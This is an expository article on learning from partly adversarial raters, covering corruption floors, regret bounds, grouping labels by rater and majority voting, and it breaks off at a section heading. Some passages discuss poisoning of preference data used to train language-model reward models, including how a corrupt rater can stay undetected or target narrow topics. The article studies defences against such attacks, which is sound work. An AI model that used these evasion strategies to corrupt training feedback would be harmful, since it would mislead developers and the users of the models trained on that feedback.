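# Learning from partly adversarial raters with rater identity, repeated labels and verified data

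## Why corrupted feedback can defeat any learner

Learning from partly adversarial raters means recovering what honest people think from judgements that include some from dishonest people. A rater is any person or system that gives such judgements. The problem is an older one in statistics and learning theory, where raters label examples, and a newer one in training AI systems, where they say which of two outputs is better. Some raters are careless, some may have a reason to mislead, and a single operator can run many accounts.

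Classical results show that when an adversary controls a fixed share of the labels, no method can reduce its error below a certain level, called the corruption floor, however many labels it has. But the proofs assume that the learner has only anonymous labels. A developer can often also record who gave each label, collect several answers to the same question, or have a few labels carefully checked.

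### From comparisons to a reward model

A rater reads two answers that a language model has given to the same question and picks the better one. This choice is called a comparison. A developer gathers many comparisons and fits a reward model to them, which gives every output a numerical score. Scores are usually linked to choices by the Bradley–Terry model (1952). It puts the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B at σ(s_A − s_B), where s_A and s_B are the two scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's score is higher by about 0.41, it is 60%.

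The developer fits the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the ones that make the recorded comparisons most probable. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard first step, followed by reinforcement learning that steers the system towards high-scoring outputs.

Ordinary fitting weights every comparison equally, whether or not it is sincere, so a rater who wants to promote B need only choose it. These false choices raise B's recorded share, which changes the fitted scores, and the scores then influence the system's answers to questions the rater never saw. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers since 2023 on such poisoning and warns that malicious feedback or altered preference labels can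 steer language models towards biased or harmful outputs.

### Random error and adversarial corruption

The corrupted share ε is the fraction of labels or raters that an adversary controls, and the honest share is α = 1 − ε. The harm a given ε does depends on whether the wrong answers are random or chosen by an adversary.

Random label errors do surprisingly little harm. Suppose each label flips with probability ε, independently of everything else. A rule with true error rate e disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label is intact, which has probability (1 − ε)e, or when the rule is right and the label is flipped, which has probability ε(1 − e). The total probability of disagreement is ε + (1 − 2ε)e. If ε is below one half, a better rule still has a lower disagreement rate than a worse one, so a learner can find the best rule by picking the one with the lowest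 rate. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, treats this preserved ranking as the central fact about random noise.

In the standard analysis, the number of labels the learner needs grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the rate of random error. That is 2.25 times as many labels as with clean data at ε = 1/6, and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. *Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) had already given an efficient algorithm for one important class of logical formulas that works at any rate of random error below one half.

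An adversary picks the wrong answers that mislead most, and theorists have formalised its powers in several ways. In Huber contamination, each observation comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a distribution Q that the adversary chooses, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. In malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, the adversary also controls a random subset of the examples, but it can replace both the item and its label, and can adapt to everything that came before.

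*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced a stronger adversary. It inspects the whole clean dataset and then chooses which examples to rewrite, where ε is the expected share rewritten (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*). Nasty noise is also called strong contamination. Work on preference data tends to assume this kind of adversary. Mandal and colleagues call their model Huber contamination, but their adversary also reads the dataset first and then alters up to an ε share of the comparisons, including the outputs being compared.

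Someone who controls a share of the rater accounts can add false labels but cannot erase other people's. This attack is close to Huber contamination or malicious noise. Someone with write access to the stored dataset is closer to the nasty adversary. The error floor is calculated differently in the two cases, as the next example shows.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that A stands for a brief answer and B for a detailed one, and that a developer wants to know which kind people prefer. In world one, honest raters prefer A 60% of the time. In world two they prefer A 40% of the time. An adversary controls one sixth of the labels. In world one it labels everything for B, and in world two it labels everything for A. Out of 600 labels, the expected counts are these:

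| | Honest labels for A | Corrupted labels for A | All labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| World one | 300 of 500 | 0 of 100 | 300 of 600 |
| World two | 200 of 500 | 100 of 100 | 300 of 600 |

The observed share for A is 50% in both worlds. If the labels arrive in random order and without names, the dataset is a series of fair coin tosses, and every possible dataset has the same probability in both worlds. The output of any procedure the learner runs on the data therefore has the same distribution in both. A procedure that must pick which kind of answer honest raters prefer will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. A procedure that estimates the honest share for A will be off by at least ten percentage points in one of them, because no number is less than ten points from both 60% and 40%.

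Increasing the number of labels from 600 to six million does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the observed share, 50%. Knowing ε does not help either. A learner that knows that exactly one sixth of the labels are corrupt, and observes an even split, can conclude only that the honest share lies between 40% and 60%. The reward model gives A and B equal scores in both worlds.

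Theorists call this situation indistinguishability, meaning that two different truths, each with suitable corruption, yield the same observed data. Total variation distance measures how far apart the two truths are. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event, which here is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The honest raters' labels make the two datasets differ by (1 − ε) times that distance, and the adversary can use its share ε of the labels to close the gap whenever the distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 1/6, that limit is exactly 0.2. An adversary with more labels than it needs can fill in the surplus honestly, as Diochnos notes of the classical proof, so extra power never hinders it.

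Random flips at the same rate would have left the two worlds distinguishable, with observed shares for A of about 57% and 43%. An adversary who could overwrite honest labels would need to corrupt only a tenth of the data. Changing 60 of world one's 360 votes for A to votes for B gives an even split, and the reverse change does the same in world two.

The split among honest raters matters as much as the adversary's strength, because the more evenly they are divided, the fewer labels the adversary needs. If they had been unanimous (100% for A in one world and none in the other), the adversary who can only add labels would have needed to supply half of all labels. If they had split 51 to 49 for A in one world and the reverse in the other, just under 2% would have been enough.

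### The classical floors

The general theorems rest on the same idea with one refinement: the adversary concentrates its effort. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an opponent with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the truth and of the learner's internal state. Their proof technique, the method of induced distributions, is easiest to follow in the version that Diochnos gives. Take two candidate rules that agree on a common item u and disagree on a rare item v, and let v turn up in a share τ of honest draws. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it submits v with the wrong label. Honest copies of v then make up (1 − ε)τ of the data and corrupted copies make up ε. If the two quantities are equal, v appears equally often with each label, whichever rule is true. The learner has to commit itself, and if it picks the wrong rule it errs on v every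 time, for an error rate of τ. Setting (1 − ε)τ = ε gives

τ = ε/(1 − ε).

For ε = 1/6 the floor is 20%, as in the two-world example and for the same reason. Valiant had suspected that learning under malicious error is feasible only when errors are very rare, and Kearns and Li presented some of their results as formal support for this suspicion.

This proof depends on the adversary being free to choose the item. Diochnos reports that when an adversary can only relabel randomly selected items, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels needs no more data than it would with random flips. This result assumes that every item has one correct label and that honest sources always give it, so honest labels form a majority on each item. Preference data break the assumption because honest people disagree about which answer is better, and in the 60/40 example the adversary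 needed no control over the items.

Against the nasty adversary, the floor on error rises to 2ε. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, summarises the argument of Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz. Two rules again differ on a single item, which now accounts for 2ε of all draws. The adversary rewrites half of the labels on that item, an ε share of the data, which leaves its labels evenly split. Any learned rule that commits to one label is then wrong on 2ε of draws if the other label is correct. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, stress that neither result depends on the size of the dataset, and that the 2ε floor applies whenever the learner has two different rules to choose between.

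Both floors are tight, because a learner that minimises disagreements with the corrupted data comes arbitrarily close to them as the data grow, though finding the minimum may take an impractical amount of computing. A learner can therefore still be useful when ε is small, but more labels cannot make it perfectly accurate.

Blanc also shows that the two formulas depend on an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that the learner must give one definite answer for each item. If it may toss a coin on the disputed item, it is wrong there only half the time in either world. The floors fall, but they do not disappear:

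| Type of corruption | Floor for definite answers | Floor with randomised answers | Values at ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | ε/(1 − ε) | ½ · ε/(1 − ε) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, unknown distribution of items | 2ε | 1.5ε | 20% and 15% |
| Nasty noise, known distribution of items | 2ε | ε | 20% and 10% |
| Nasty noise that changes labels only | 2ε | ε | 20% and 10% |

A reward model outputs probabilities, so it behaves more like the randomised learner. In the two-world example it outputs 50%, which is ten percentage points from the truth in either world, or half the difference between the two worlds' true probabilities.

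### The corruption term in regret bounds

Error rates suit a learner that trains on a fixed dataset and then stops. For a system that learns while it acts, theorists use regret, the difference between the total reward the best available choice would have given over T rounds and the total reward the system's choices gave. A bandit problem is a sequence of such choices with feedback after each one. In the dueling bandit, the version closest to preference data, the system offers two options per round and a person says which is better.

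*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines the regret in a round as the sum of the probabilities that the best option would beat each of the two options shown, minus one. If both options shown are the best one, each probability is one half and the regret is zero.

With honest feedback, regret in their setting grows roughly as √T, so the average per round falls towards zero. Corruption adds a term that no algorithm can remove. Cheng and colleagues prove that regret must be at least of order d · max(√T, C), where d is the number of dimensions that describe an option and C is the total amount of corruption, which they write as T^ρ for some ρ between 0 and 1. The larger of two numbers is within a factor of two of their sum, so corruption in effect adds C to the usual √T. The bound holds even if the corruption fades over time on a schedule that the learner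 knows, as it might when people gradually work out what they like.

Papers define C differently, so anyone comparing their bounds has to check what it counts. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, C adds up shifts in how much better one option seems to the person than the other. A small shift changes the probability of each choice only slightly. They report that Agarwal and colleagues (2021) and Di and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached lower bounds of the same order with a budget of flips, where each flip reverses the recorded winner.

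If we ignore constants and dimension, √T is 1,000 for a million rounds, so an adversary who flips a few hundred outcomes adds less regret than the learner's ordinary uncertainty does. An adversary who flips 1% of the outcomes makes 10,000 flips and adds more. Any fixed corrupted share ε eventually becomes the larger source of regret, because C = εT grows in proportion to T, faster than √T. The average regret per round then settles at a level proportional to ε, which is the corruption floor expressed as regret per round.

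For fixed datasets of comparisons, the corruption budget is a share ε of the pairs, and the error is how far the trained system falls short of a target system. Nika and colleagues, who study several interacting agents, bound this error with two main parts. The first shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, while the second depends on ε and does not shrink as comparisons are added. If the data cover every relevant kind of behaviour well, the second part is nearly proportional to ε. With thinner coverage it grows as √ε, so 1% corruption adds as much to the bound as 10% would if the bound were proportional, ignoring constants. Mandal and colleagues obtain the same two rates for a single agent.

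These guarantees are for particular algorithms, so a better algorithm might improve on them. They also assume that reward is a linear function of known features, so they don't cover a reward model built on a large neural network. Nika and colleagues say they keep to the linear case partly because they know of no corruption-robust fitting procedure that covers much more.

### Three premises that a developer can change

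The two-world argument holds only if the labels are pooled with no record of which rater gave them, the learner ignores how different raters answered the same item, and the learner has no label it knows to be true. Each condition concerns how the data was collected, and dropping each one leads to a different family of methods.

Knowing which rater gave each label can help a learner detect corruption. Suppose that the 600 labels came from N = 6 raters who gave k = 100 labels each, and that one rater is corrupt. In world one, five raters choose A about 60% of the time and one never does. In world two, five choose A about 40% of the time and one always does. Both worlds produce about the same total number of A labels, but the records grouped by rater differ, so a learner that trusts the majority of raters can tell the worlds apart. Konstantinov and colleagues prove more generally that if fewer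 than half of the sources are corrupt, a learner that compares sources with one another can approach the best possible error as the number of labels per source grows. If the learner merges the sources first, an adversary can keep its error above ε/(8(1 − ε)) with a probability of more than one in twenty, no matter how much data the learner has. A subtler adversary would keep its raters' habits within a plausible range, which leaves a smaller minimum error that depends on k.

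Repeated labels can reveal which world we are in through the pattern of agreement among raters. Suppose r = 6 raters judge every pair and, for simplicity, honest raters always agree with one another, so that 60% now means that A is the better answer in 60% of pairs. In world one, the single corrupt rater always votes for B, which produces five-to-one splits in favour of A on 60% of pairs and unanimous votes for B on the rest. In world two, the corrupt rater always votes for A, so the five-to-one splits favour B on 60% of pairs and the unanimous votes favour A. The overall share of votes for A is 50% in both worlds, but the patterns of agreement differ. The method becomes less effective as honest raters disagree more with one another.

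Rater identities and repeated labels cannot show which raters are honest if half the raters are corrupt and always give the opposite of the honest answer. The records then show two groups of equal size that disagree on every item, and they would look the same if the honest and corrupt groups were swapped. Kearns and Li note that an error rate of one half makes learning impossible for any algorithm, since the labels are then no more informative than fair coin tosses. To choose between the groups, a developer needs outside information, such as a few verified answers.

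## Keeping labels grouped by rater

If honest raters outnumber corrupt ones, a developer can greatly lower the corruption floor by storing an account number with each label, so that the learner can compare raters. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives an example with three raters, one of them corrupt, who each answer many questions. The learner averages the two raters whose answer rates are closest. If both are honest, the average is accurate. If one is corrupt, its rate must be closer to its honest partner's than the two honest raters' rates are to each other, so it can shift the average only slightly.

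### The spread of answer rates

In the one-sixth example, with 100 labels from each of six raters, an honest rater who prefers A 60% of the time will choose it in about 60 comparisons, give or take 5. Grouped by rater, the two worlds look like this:

| | Five honest raters | Corrupt rater | Average of all six | Median | Standard deviation across raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World one | about 60% for A | 0% for A | 50% | about 60% | about 23 points |
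| World two | about 40% for A | 100% for A | 50% | about 40% | about 23 points |

If all six raters chose A half the time, chance would spread their rates by only about 5 points. The actual spread is 23 points, so something is wrong, and the cluster of five shows which world the learner is in. Even the median, which needs no special algorithm, gives roughly the right answer.

The adversary can respond by keeping its rater's rate close enough to the honest rate to escape detection, but the rater then does little harm. In world one, a corrupt rater has to choose A in about 45 of its 100 comparisons to stay within three standard deviations of the honest rate. This lowers the panel's average by about 2.5 points instead of 10. If every rater gives 400 labels, chance variation halves and the same strategy lowers the average by only about 1.2 points.

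With a very large panel, the learner can measure exactly how common each possible record is, and we can calculate what share the adversary must control to make the 60% and 40% worlds identical. When the labels were pooled, it needed one sixth of them. With 100 labels per rater, it would need about 49% of the raters, because the honest raters' counts in the two worlds hardly overlap (their total variation distance is about 0.96). An adversary with only one sixth of the raters can still make honest shares of 51.3% and 48.7% look the same, but that gap is about 2.5 points, compared with 20 when the labels were pooled.

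### Why the protection grows with the square root of k

Suppose the honest share for A is near one half and differs by a small amount γ between two worlds. In k labels from one honest rater, the expected number of votes for A differs by kγ, while the standard deviation of that number is about √k/2. The ratio of the difference to the standard deviation therefore grows as √k. The total variation distance between the worlds is γ for a single label and about 0.8γ√k for a record of k labels. If γ is one percentage point, the distance rises from 0.01 for one label to about 0.08 for 100.

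Even with labels grouped by rater, an adversary who corrupts a share ε of the raters can close a distance of at most ε/(1 − ε). That distance is now measured between whole records, so the largest difference the adversary can hide is about 1.25 · ε/((1 − ε)√k). Recruiting more raters helps the learner estimate more precisely how common each record is, but it does not change this limit.

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) introduced the problem in this form and proved matching bounds. Its motivating example is phone keyboards that learn from millions of people, each of whom types too little to learn from alone. In the paper's model, each rater supplies at least k labels, and each label takes one of n values. For a single kind of comparison, n is 2. If a developer wants a separate preference share for each of 20 topics, each label combines a topic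 and a choice, so n is 40. An honest rater's labels are independent draws from a distribution within total variation distance η of the target distribution. Corrupt raters can submit anything and can look at the honest records first.

For ε below 1/900, Qiao and Valiant give a method with error O(η + ε/√k), where O(·) means "at most a constant times". They also prove that no method can bring the error below 2η + ε/√(2k) with probability greater than one half, even with infinitely many raters. Both bounds measure error by adding up the absolute errors over all possible answers. When there are only two answers, an error of one point in A's share is also an error of one point in B's, so the error in the preference share is half of the figure in the bound. With ε = 0.1, the corruption term of the lower bound takes these values:

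| Labels per rater (k) | ε/√(2k) | Resulting error in the preference share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.5 points |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.25 points |
| 800 | 0.0025 | 0.125 points |

Halving the floor takes four times as many labels from each rater. The formula's constants are not exact. For the one-sixth adversary and 100 labels per rater, it gives a hidden gap of about 1.2 points, whereas the direct calculation above gave 2.5, because the proof doesn't use all of the adversary's capacity.

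The proof builds two worlds, as in the pooled case, but the adversary now has to match whole records. Suppose ε = 0.1 and k = 50, and honest raters choose A 49.5% of the time in one world and 50.5% in the other. The total variation distance between their 50-label records is then at most ε. Taking the larger of the two probabilities for every possible record gives values that sum to one plus this distance, which is at most 1 + ε and so at most 1/(1 − ε). Dividing these values by their sum gives a probability distribution over records, and the adversary makes the observed data follow it in both worlds. The honest raters contribute (1 − ε) times their own distribution, and the corrupt raters supply the rest. The amount they supply is never negative, because the sum was at most 1/(1 − ε), so the adversary never has to remove an honest record. The learner sees the same distribution of data in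 both worlds, so its estimate must be off by at least half the gap between the two rates in one of them.

The guarantee for Qiao and Valiant's own method is much looser than the floor. The method's error in a preference share is provably at most 3η + 60ε/√k. When η is zero, plain pooling is never off by more than ε, so the guarantee improves on pooling only when each rater gives more than 3,600 labels. The theorem establishes how the error shrinks with k, but it is not a forecast for a panel of a given size.

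### What honest disagreement costs

The 2η term in the lower bound stays the same however many labels each rater gives. Suppose a developer wants to know what all its users prefer, but its raters, though honest, favour detailed answers three percentage points more often than the users do. Every rater has the same lean, so comparing them doesn't reveal it, and the estimate is three points off even without an adversary. As raters give more labels, even a small η term soon exceeds the corruption term. With ε = 0.1 and one percentage point of honest disagreement, this happens once each rater gives 13 labels.

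Disagreement among honest raters is also harmful when it has no common direction, because it makes corrupt raters harder to detect. If honest raters' true rates of choosing A range from 40% to 80% and average 60%, a corrupt rater can choose A 40% of the time without standing out, and more labels will not expose it. If a tenth of the panel does this, the panel's average falls by two points, to 58%.

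Grouping gives no protection when honest raters differ from one another but each always gives the same answer. The 60/40 split in the two-world example might arise this way, with 60% of people always preferring the brief answer and 40% always preferring the detailed one. Suppose there are 600 raters. In world one, 300 honest raters always vote for A, while 200 honest and 100 corrupt raters always vote for B. In world two, 200 honest and 100 corrupt raters always vote for A, while 300 honest raters always vote for B. Both worlds produce the same data, with 300 raters who always choose A and 300 who always choose B. Each rater's later labels repeat the first, so a record of k labels is worth no more than a single label, and the pooled-data floor applies in full. The value of grouping therefore depends on how much of the variation in honest answers is within each person rather than between people.

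### Methods that run in reasonable time

For a two-way choice, Qiao and Valiant's method takes little computation. It counts each rater's votes for A, makes a histogram of the counts, and tries candidate values for the honest share. It accepts a value if honest raters with shares near it could have produced nearly the same histogram. With n possible answers, however, the method repeats this for every subset of answers, which means about a trillion subsets for the 40 combinations of topic and choice. Their alternative method avoids the subsets, but its running time grows so fast with k that it is practical only for very short records.

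Jain and Orlitsky's method runs in polynomial time and works for any fraction of corrupt raters below one half, although they derive explicit constants only up to 0.4. The method deletes suspicious raters and pools the answers of the rest. For a given subset of answers, such as all votes for A, it computes the share of each rater's answers that fall in the subset, then takes the median across raters. A rater close to the median gets a score of zero, and any other rater's score is the squared distance from the median. If the total score is higher than an honest panel would produce, the method deletes raters at random with probabilities proportional to their scores. Each deletion removes a corrupt rater with probability at least 95%, so nearly all the honest raters remain.

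To find the subsets that need this treatment, the method compares the observed variance across raters with the variance that chance alone would produce. If all raters shared the same true rate p, their observed rates would have variance p(1 − p)/k. In the six-rater example, the pooled rate of 50% gives an expected variance of 0.0025, but the observed variance is about 0.05. Jain and Orlitsky prove that any corruption large enough to matter creates a large gap between the two variances. An existing approximation algorithm can find, in polynomial time, a subset whose gap is at least 56% of the largest. The method stops when no large gap remains.

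The resulting error is O(η + ε√(log(1/ε)/k)). Ignoring constants, this exceeds the floor by a factor of about √log(1/ε), which is about 1.5 at ε = 0.1.

Jain and Orlitsky's method was fast enough to run on simulated data, a test nobody had done for this problem. They compared it with naive pooling and with an oracle that knows which raters are corrupt and ignores them. They tried adversaries at different distances from the honest distribution and reported the results for the most harmful one. With 1,000 labels per rater and 40% of raters corrupt, the method nearly matched the oracle and had a far smaller error than pooling. It remained accurate with 49% corrupt. As they added raters, the oracle's error kept falling while the method's levelled off, as the lower bound predicts.

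These results are much better than the proven bound, which at the same settings is weaker than the trivial guarantee for pooling. But the simulated adversaries drew their labels from a fixed distribution, and a real adversary could coordinate its accounts more cleverly. Disagreement among honest raters is probably the harder problem with human raters, and none of the four reported plots varies it.

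Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, reach the same error rate with a different technique and give evidence that fast algorithms cannot avoid the extra logarithmic factor. They study algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, as many standard methods do. For records longer than about log(1/ε) labels, they show that no such algorithm with polynomial resources can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor. For shorter records, pooling already does about as well. They also prove that honest disagreement adds only a term proportional to η to their method's error.

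They mainly study privacy, which matters here because grouping requires a developer to keep each person's answers together. They construct estimators whose output distribution changes very little if someone replaces one person's entire record. A developer can therefore link labels to accounts for the analysis and still publish an estimate that reveals little about any individual. The same estimators tolerate a small share of corrupt raters, as long as the developer does not demand more accuracy than the robust rate allows.

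### From answer rates to learned rules

A reward model has to predict choices on items that no rater has seen, which is harder than estimating the rate at which people prefer brief answers. Konstantinov and colleagues study this prediction task for a general learner that picks a rule from a family of candidates. Their method again filters raters, but it compares them by how they would affect training.

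For each pair of raters, the learner computes a discrepancy distance, which is the largest difference between any candidate rule's error rates on the two raters' labels. It keeps each rater who is within a set threshold of at least half of the others, and trains on the merged labels of everyone it keeps. Suppose the only candidate rules are "A is better" and "B is better". In world one, "A is better" is wrong on about 40% of an honest rater's labels and all of the corrupt rater's labels, so the two raters are about 60 percentage points apart. Two honest raters with 100 labels each typically differ by 5 or 6 points.

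The filter relies on an honest majority. A rater who is close to at least half of the others must be close to at least one honest rater, so including that rater's labels cannot make any rule look much better or worse than it is. Honest raters pass with high probability because the distances between them shrink as k grows. The learner does not need to know ε, and if no rater is corrupt, it learns at the ordinary rate.

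When the adversary controls a fixed set of accounts, the learned rule's error exceeds that of the best rule by an amount of order

1/√(αNk) + ε/√k,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The term 1/√(αNk) is the usual statistical error from αNk honest labels. The term ε/√k is the error of learning from one rater alone, multiplied by the corrupted share. With 100 raters, 200 labels each and ε = 0.1, the sum is about 0.015. An honest rater who trained on their own 200 labels would face an error of order 0.07, so honest parties gain from sharing data even when some of the others are malicious.

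If the adversary can inspect all the data before choosing which raters to corrupt, the proven rate contains the fourth root of ε instead of ε, which makes the corruption term more than five times as large at ε = 0.1. Konstantinov and colleagues believe the larger term comes from their proof technique and the true rate is better.

The formula also indicates how to divide a fixed labelling budget. With 20,000 labels and ε = 0.1, the options compare as follows, again ignoring constants:

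| Raters (N) | Labels per rater (k) | 1/√(αNk) | ε/√k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.011 |

On this measure, a few busy raters are better than many occasional ones. But the analysis assumes that all honest raters label in the same way, and real ones do not. If their true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 18 honest raters will typically miss the population's average by nearly 5 points, and the average of 90 by about 2. A small panel may therefore represent the population badly even if it resists corruption well. Also, ε counts accounts, so an adversary can raise it by opening fake ones.

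The analysis also assumes that every honest rater draws items from the same pool. If one rater gets coding questions and another gets poems, their labels will differ even if their tastes are identical, and the filter may reject an honest person. A developer can avoid this by assigning items at random. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a result by Qiao (2018) showing that when honest sources see different kinds of items, a learner can still find a good rule for each source but cannot robustly find one rule that serves them all.

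The filter has a more serious limitation with large reward models, because the rate omits a factor that depends on how flexible the family of rules is. For a family with d effective parameters, the error from k labels is typically of order √(d/k). With 200 labels per rater and thousands of parameters, some rule will fit one honest rater's labels well and another's badly, so all raters look far apart and the filter cannot separate honest raters from adversarial ones. Computing the distance would also require searching over every setting of the network, and Konstantinov and colleagues do not analyse how much computation this would take. A developer could still apply the filter to a simpler summary, such as each rater's preference for longer answers, to catch raters who are unusual in that respect. Jain and Orlitsky's bound does not have this problem with flexible families, because its corruption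 term does not grow with the number of possible answers, although their method needs more raters as that number rises.

### Why more raters are not enough

Grouping helps because the learner knows which account gave each label. The adversary's restriction to certain accounts doesn't explain the benefit, because Konstantinov and colleagues' lower bound for merged labels already assumes that restriction.

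Konstantinov and colleagues also prove a limit for learners that do use the account numbers. For any such learner, there is a case in which a perfect rule exists but the learner's error exceeds ε/(8k) with probability greater than 1/20. The bound does not depend on the number of raters, so recruiting more of them cannot bring this worst-case error to zero unless k, the number of labels per rater, also grows.

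The rare-item argument behind the classical floors also explains a floor of this form. If the disputed item makes up a share τ of all items, an honest rater's record differs between the two worlds only if it includes that item, which happens with probability at most kτ. The adversary can, as usual, hide a difference of up to ε/(1 − ε), so it can hide any disagreement about an item with τ up to ε/((1 − ε)k). For ε = 0.1 and k = 200, that limit is about one in 1,800 items. Each rater sees such an item so rarely that grouping adds almost nothing to the evidence about it. This is why raters who answer normally except on a narrow topic are hard to catch.

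The lower bound shrinks as 1/k but the filter's guarantee shrinks only as 1/√k, which leaves a gap between them. In some problems the slower rate is unavoidable. Qiao and Valiant's lower bound for answer rates shrinks as 1/√k, and Konstantinov and colleagues cite two papers from 2018 with lower bounds of the same order for training across many machines. In all of these cases an honest rater's labels are noisy, which makes a corrupt rater harder to detect. Preference labels are noisy too, so 1/√k is the more realistic rate to expect for them.

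In the filter's guarantee, the corruption term is larger than the statistical term once N exceeds 1/(αε²), for any k. This threshold is about 110 raters for ε = 0.1 and about 10,000 for ε = 0.01. Above it, a developer gains more by asking existing raters for more labels than by recruiting new ones.

### When every rater may be wrong

All the methods above assume that some raters, usually a majority, are honest and close to the target. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In each of T rounds, a system produces an output, and N sources, which might be people, other AI models or automated checks, each judge whether it is better than the output of a fixed reference system. In any round, a source's probability of preferring the system's output may differ from an ideal judge's, but the gaps for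 each source can add up to no more than a budget ω over all rounds. Since every source has this budget, all of them may be imperfect.

Regret here is the total shortfall in the ideal judge's probability of preferring the system's output, compared with the best available system. Up to factors that depend on the problem's complexity, Shi and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order √(T/N) + ω, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms. More sources reduce the first term, which comes from random noise, because the learner can average N labels per round, but they don't reduce ω.

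The proof of the lower bound again uses two worlds, with two possible outputs. The ideal judge prefers the better output to the reference with probability ½ + ω/T and the worse one with probability ½, and the worlds differ in which output is better. Every source always answers by tossing a fair coin. This differs from the ideal judge by ω/T in each round when the learner chooses the better output and not at all in other rounds, so no source exceeds its budget of ω over T rounds. The learner sees only coin tosses in both worlds, so averaged over the two worlds it picks the worse output half the time and has a regret of ω/2. With 10,000 rounds and ω = 50, the sources favor the better output 50% of the time instead of the ideal 50.5%, and the regret is at least 25 in at least one world. Adding sources or recording who gave each label would not help, because every source's labels follow the same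 distribution in both worlds.

If every rater may be biased in the same direction, the learner cannot distinguish the bias from the truth, and the average deviation per round, ω/T, has the same role as η in Qiao and Valiant's bound. Regret per round can fall to zero only if ω/T does. Extra sources stop being useful once ω exceeds roughly √(T/N), which is 10 for 10,000 rounds and 100 sources.

A learner can still do much worse than this floor. Shi and colleagues consider a standard method that pools all labels, weights them equally and allows only for random noise in its confidence range. They show that its regret can reach the order of ω√T, up to the maximum of T. With ω = 50, 10,000 rounds and 100 sources, that is about 5,000, against about 60 for their own algorithm, ignoring constants. The method does badly because its confidence range is too narrow. A small bias can push the true preferences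 outside that range, and the method then keeps choosing a bad output because its estimate for that output is too high. Their analysis of the size of the effect draws on earlier work on corrupted bandits.

Their remedy does not use rater identity. It effectively averages the labels from all sources in each round, and it gives less weight to rounds in which the model was very uncertain, where a biased label would have had the most influence. The developer must supply an upper limit for ω, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real deviation exceeds that limit.

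A panel can include a few hostile accounts among honest raters who share a bias. The bias might come from an instruction sheet that favours long answers, or from using several AI raters built on the same model. Grouping labels by rater helps against the hostile accounts, but Konstantinov and colleagues' filter would keep all the biased raters because they agree with one another.

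## Asking several raters about the same item

Comparing raters by their overall habits works poorly when each rater labels only a few items. A developer can instead collect r labels on every item, each from a different rater, and compare them. The simplest way to combine the labels is a majority vote, but weighting votes by each rater's estimated reliability can do better.

### How accurate a majority is

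Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, that an honest rater gives it 73% of the time, and that raters err independently. A panel of five honest raters reaches the right verdict if at least three of them are right. The probability of this is

10(0.73)³(0.27)² + 5(0.73)⁴(0.27) + (0.73)⁵ ≈ 0.87.

Now suppose that a fifth of the raters in a large pool are corrupt and always give the wrong answer. A rater picked at random is right with probability 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.584, and five votes produce the right verdict only 65% of the time. A single honest rater would do better. With other panel sizes, the majority is right this often:

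| Votes per item (r) | No corrupt raters | 20% corrupt | 40% corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 58% | 44% |
| 5 | 87% | 65% | 38% |
| 9 | 93% | 70% | 35% |
| 25 | 99% | 80% | 26% |

If a random rater is right with probability p above one half, Hoeffding's inequality says that a majority vote of r raters is wrong with probability at most e^(−2r(p − ½)²). Errors fall exponentially as r grows, at a rate that depends on the square of p's margin above one half. Corrupting a fifth of the pool cuts that margin from 23 percentage points to 8.4, and the panel then needs about 45 votes to be as accurate as five honest votes.

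When p is below one half, extra votes make the verdict worse, as in the last column. If honest raters are right with probability a, then p = (1 − ε)a, which equals one half when

ε = 1 − 1/(2a).

For a = 0.73, this limit is 31.5%. It rises to 44% if honest raters are right 90% of the time and to 50% if they never err, and it falls to one sixth if they are right 60% of the time. One sixth is also the share that made the two worlds indistinguishable when honest raters split 60 to 40, because in both cases the corrupted votes produce an even split. A majority vote removes random error from each item's label, but it does not raise the corrupted share that a developer can tolerate.

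Average accuracy can also hide items on which the majority is wrong. Suppose honest raters are right 86% of the time on the easier half of the items and 60% on the harder half, which still averages 73%. If a fifth of the pool is corrupt, a random vote is right 69% of the time on easy items and 48% on hard ones. As the panel grows, the majority vote becomes almost always right on the easy items and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

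### What agreement reveals

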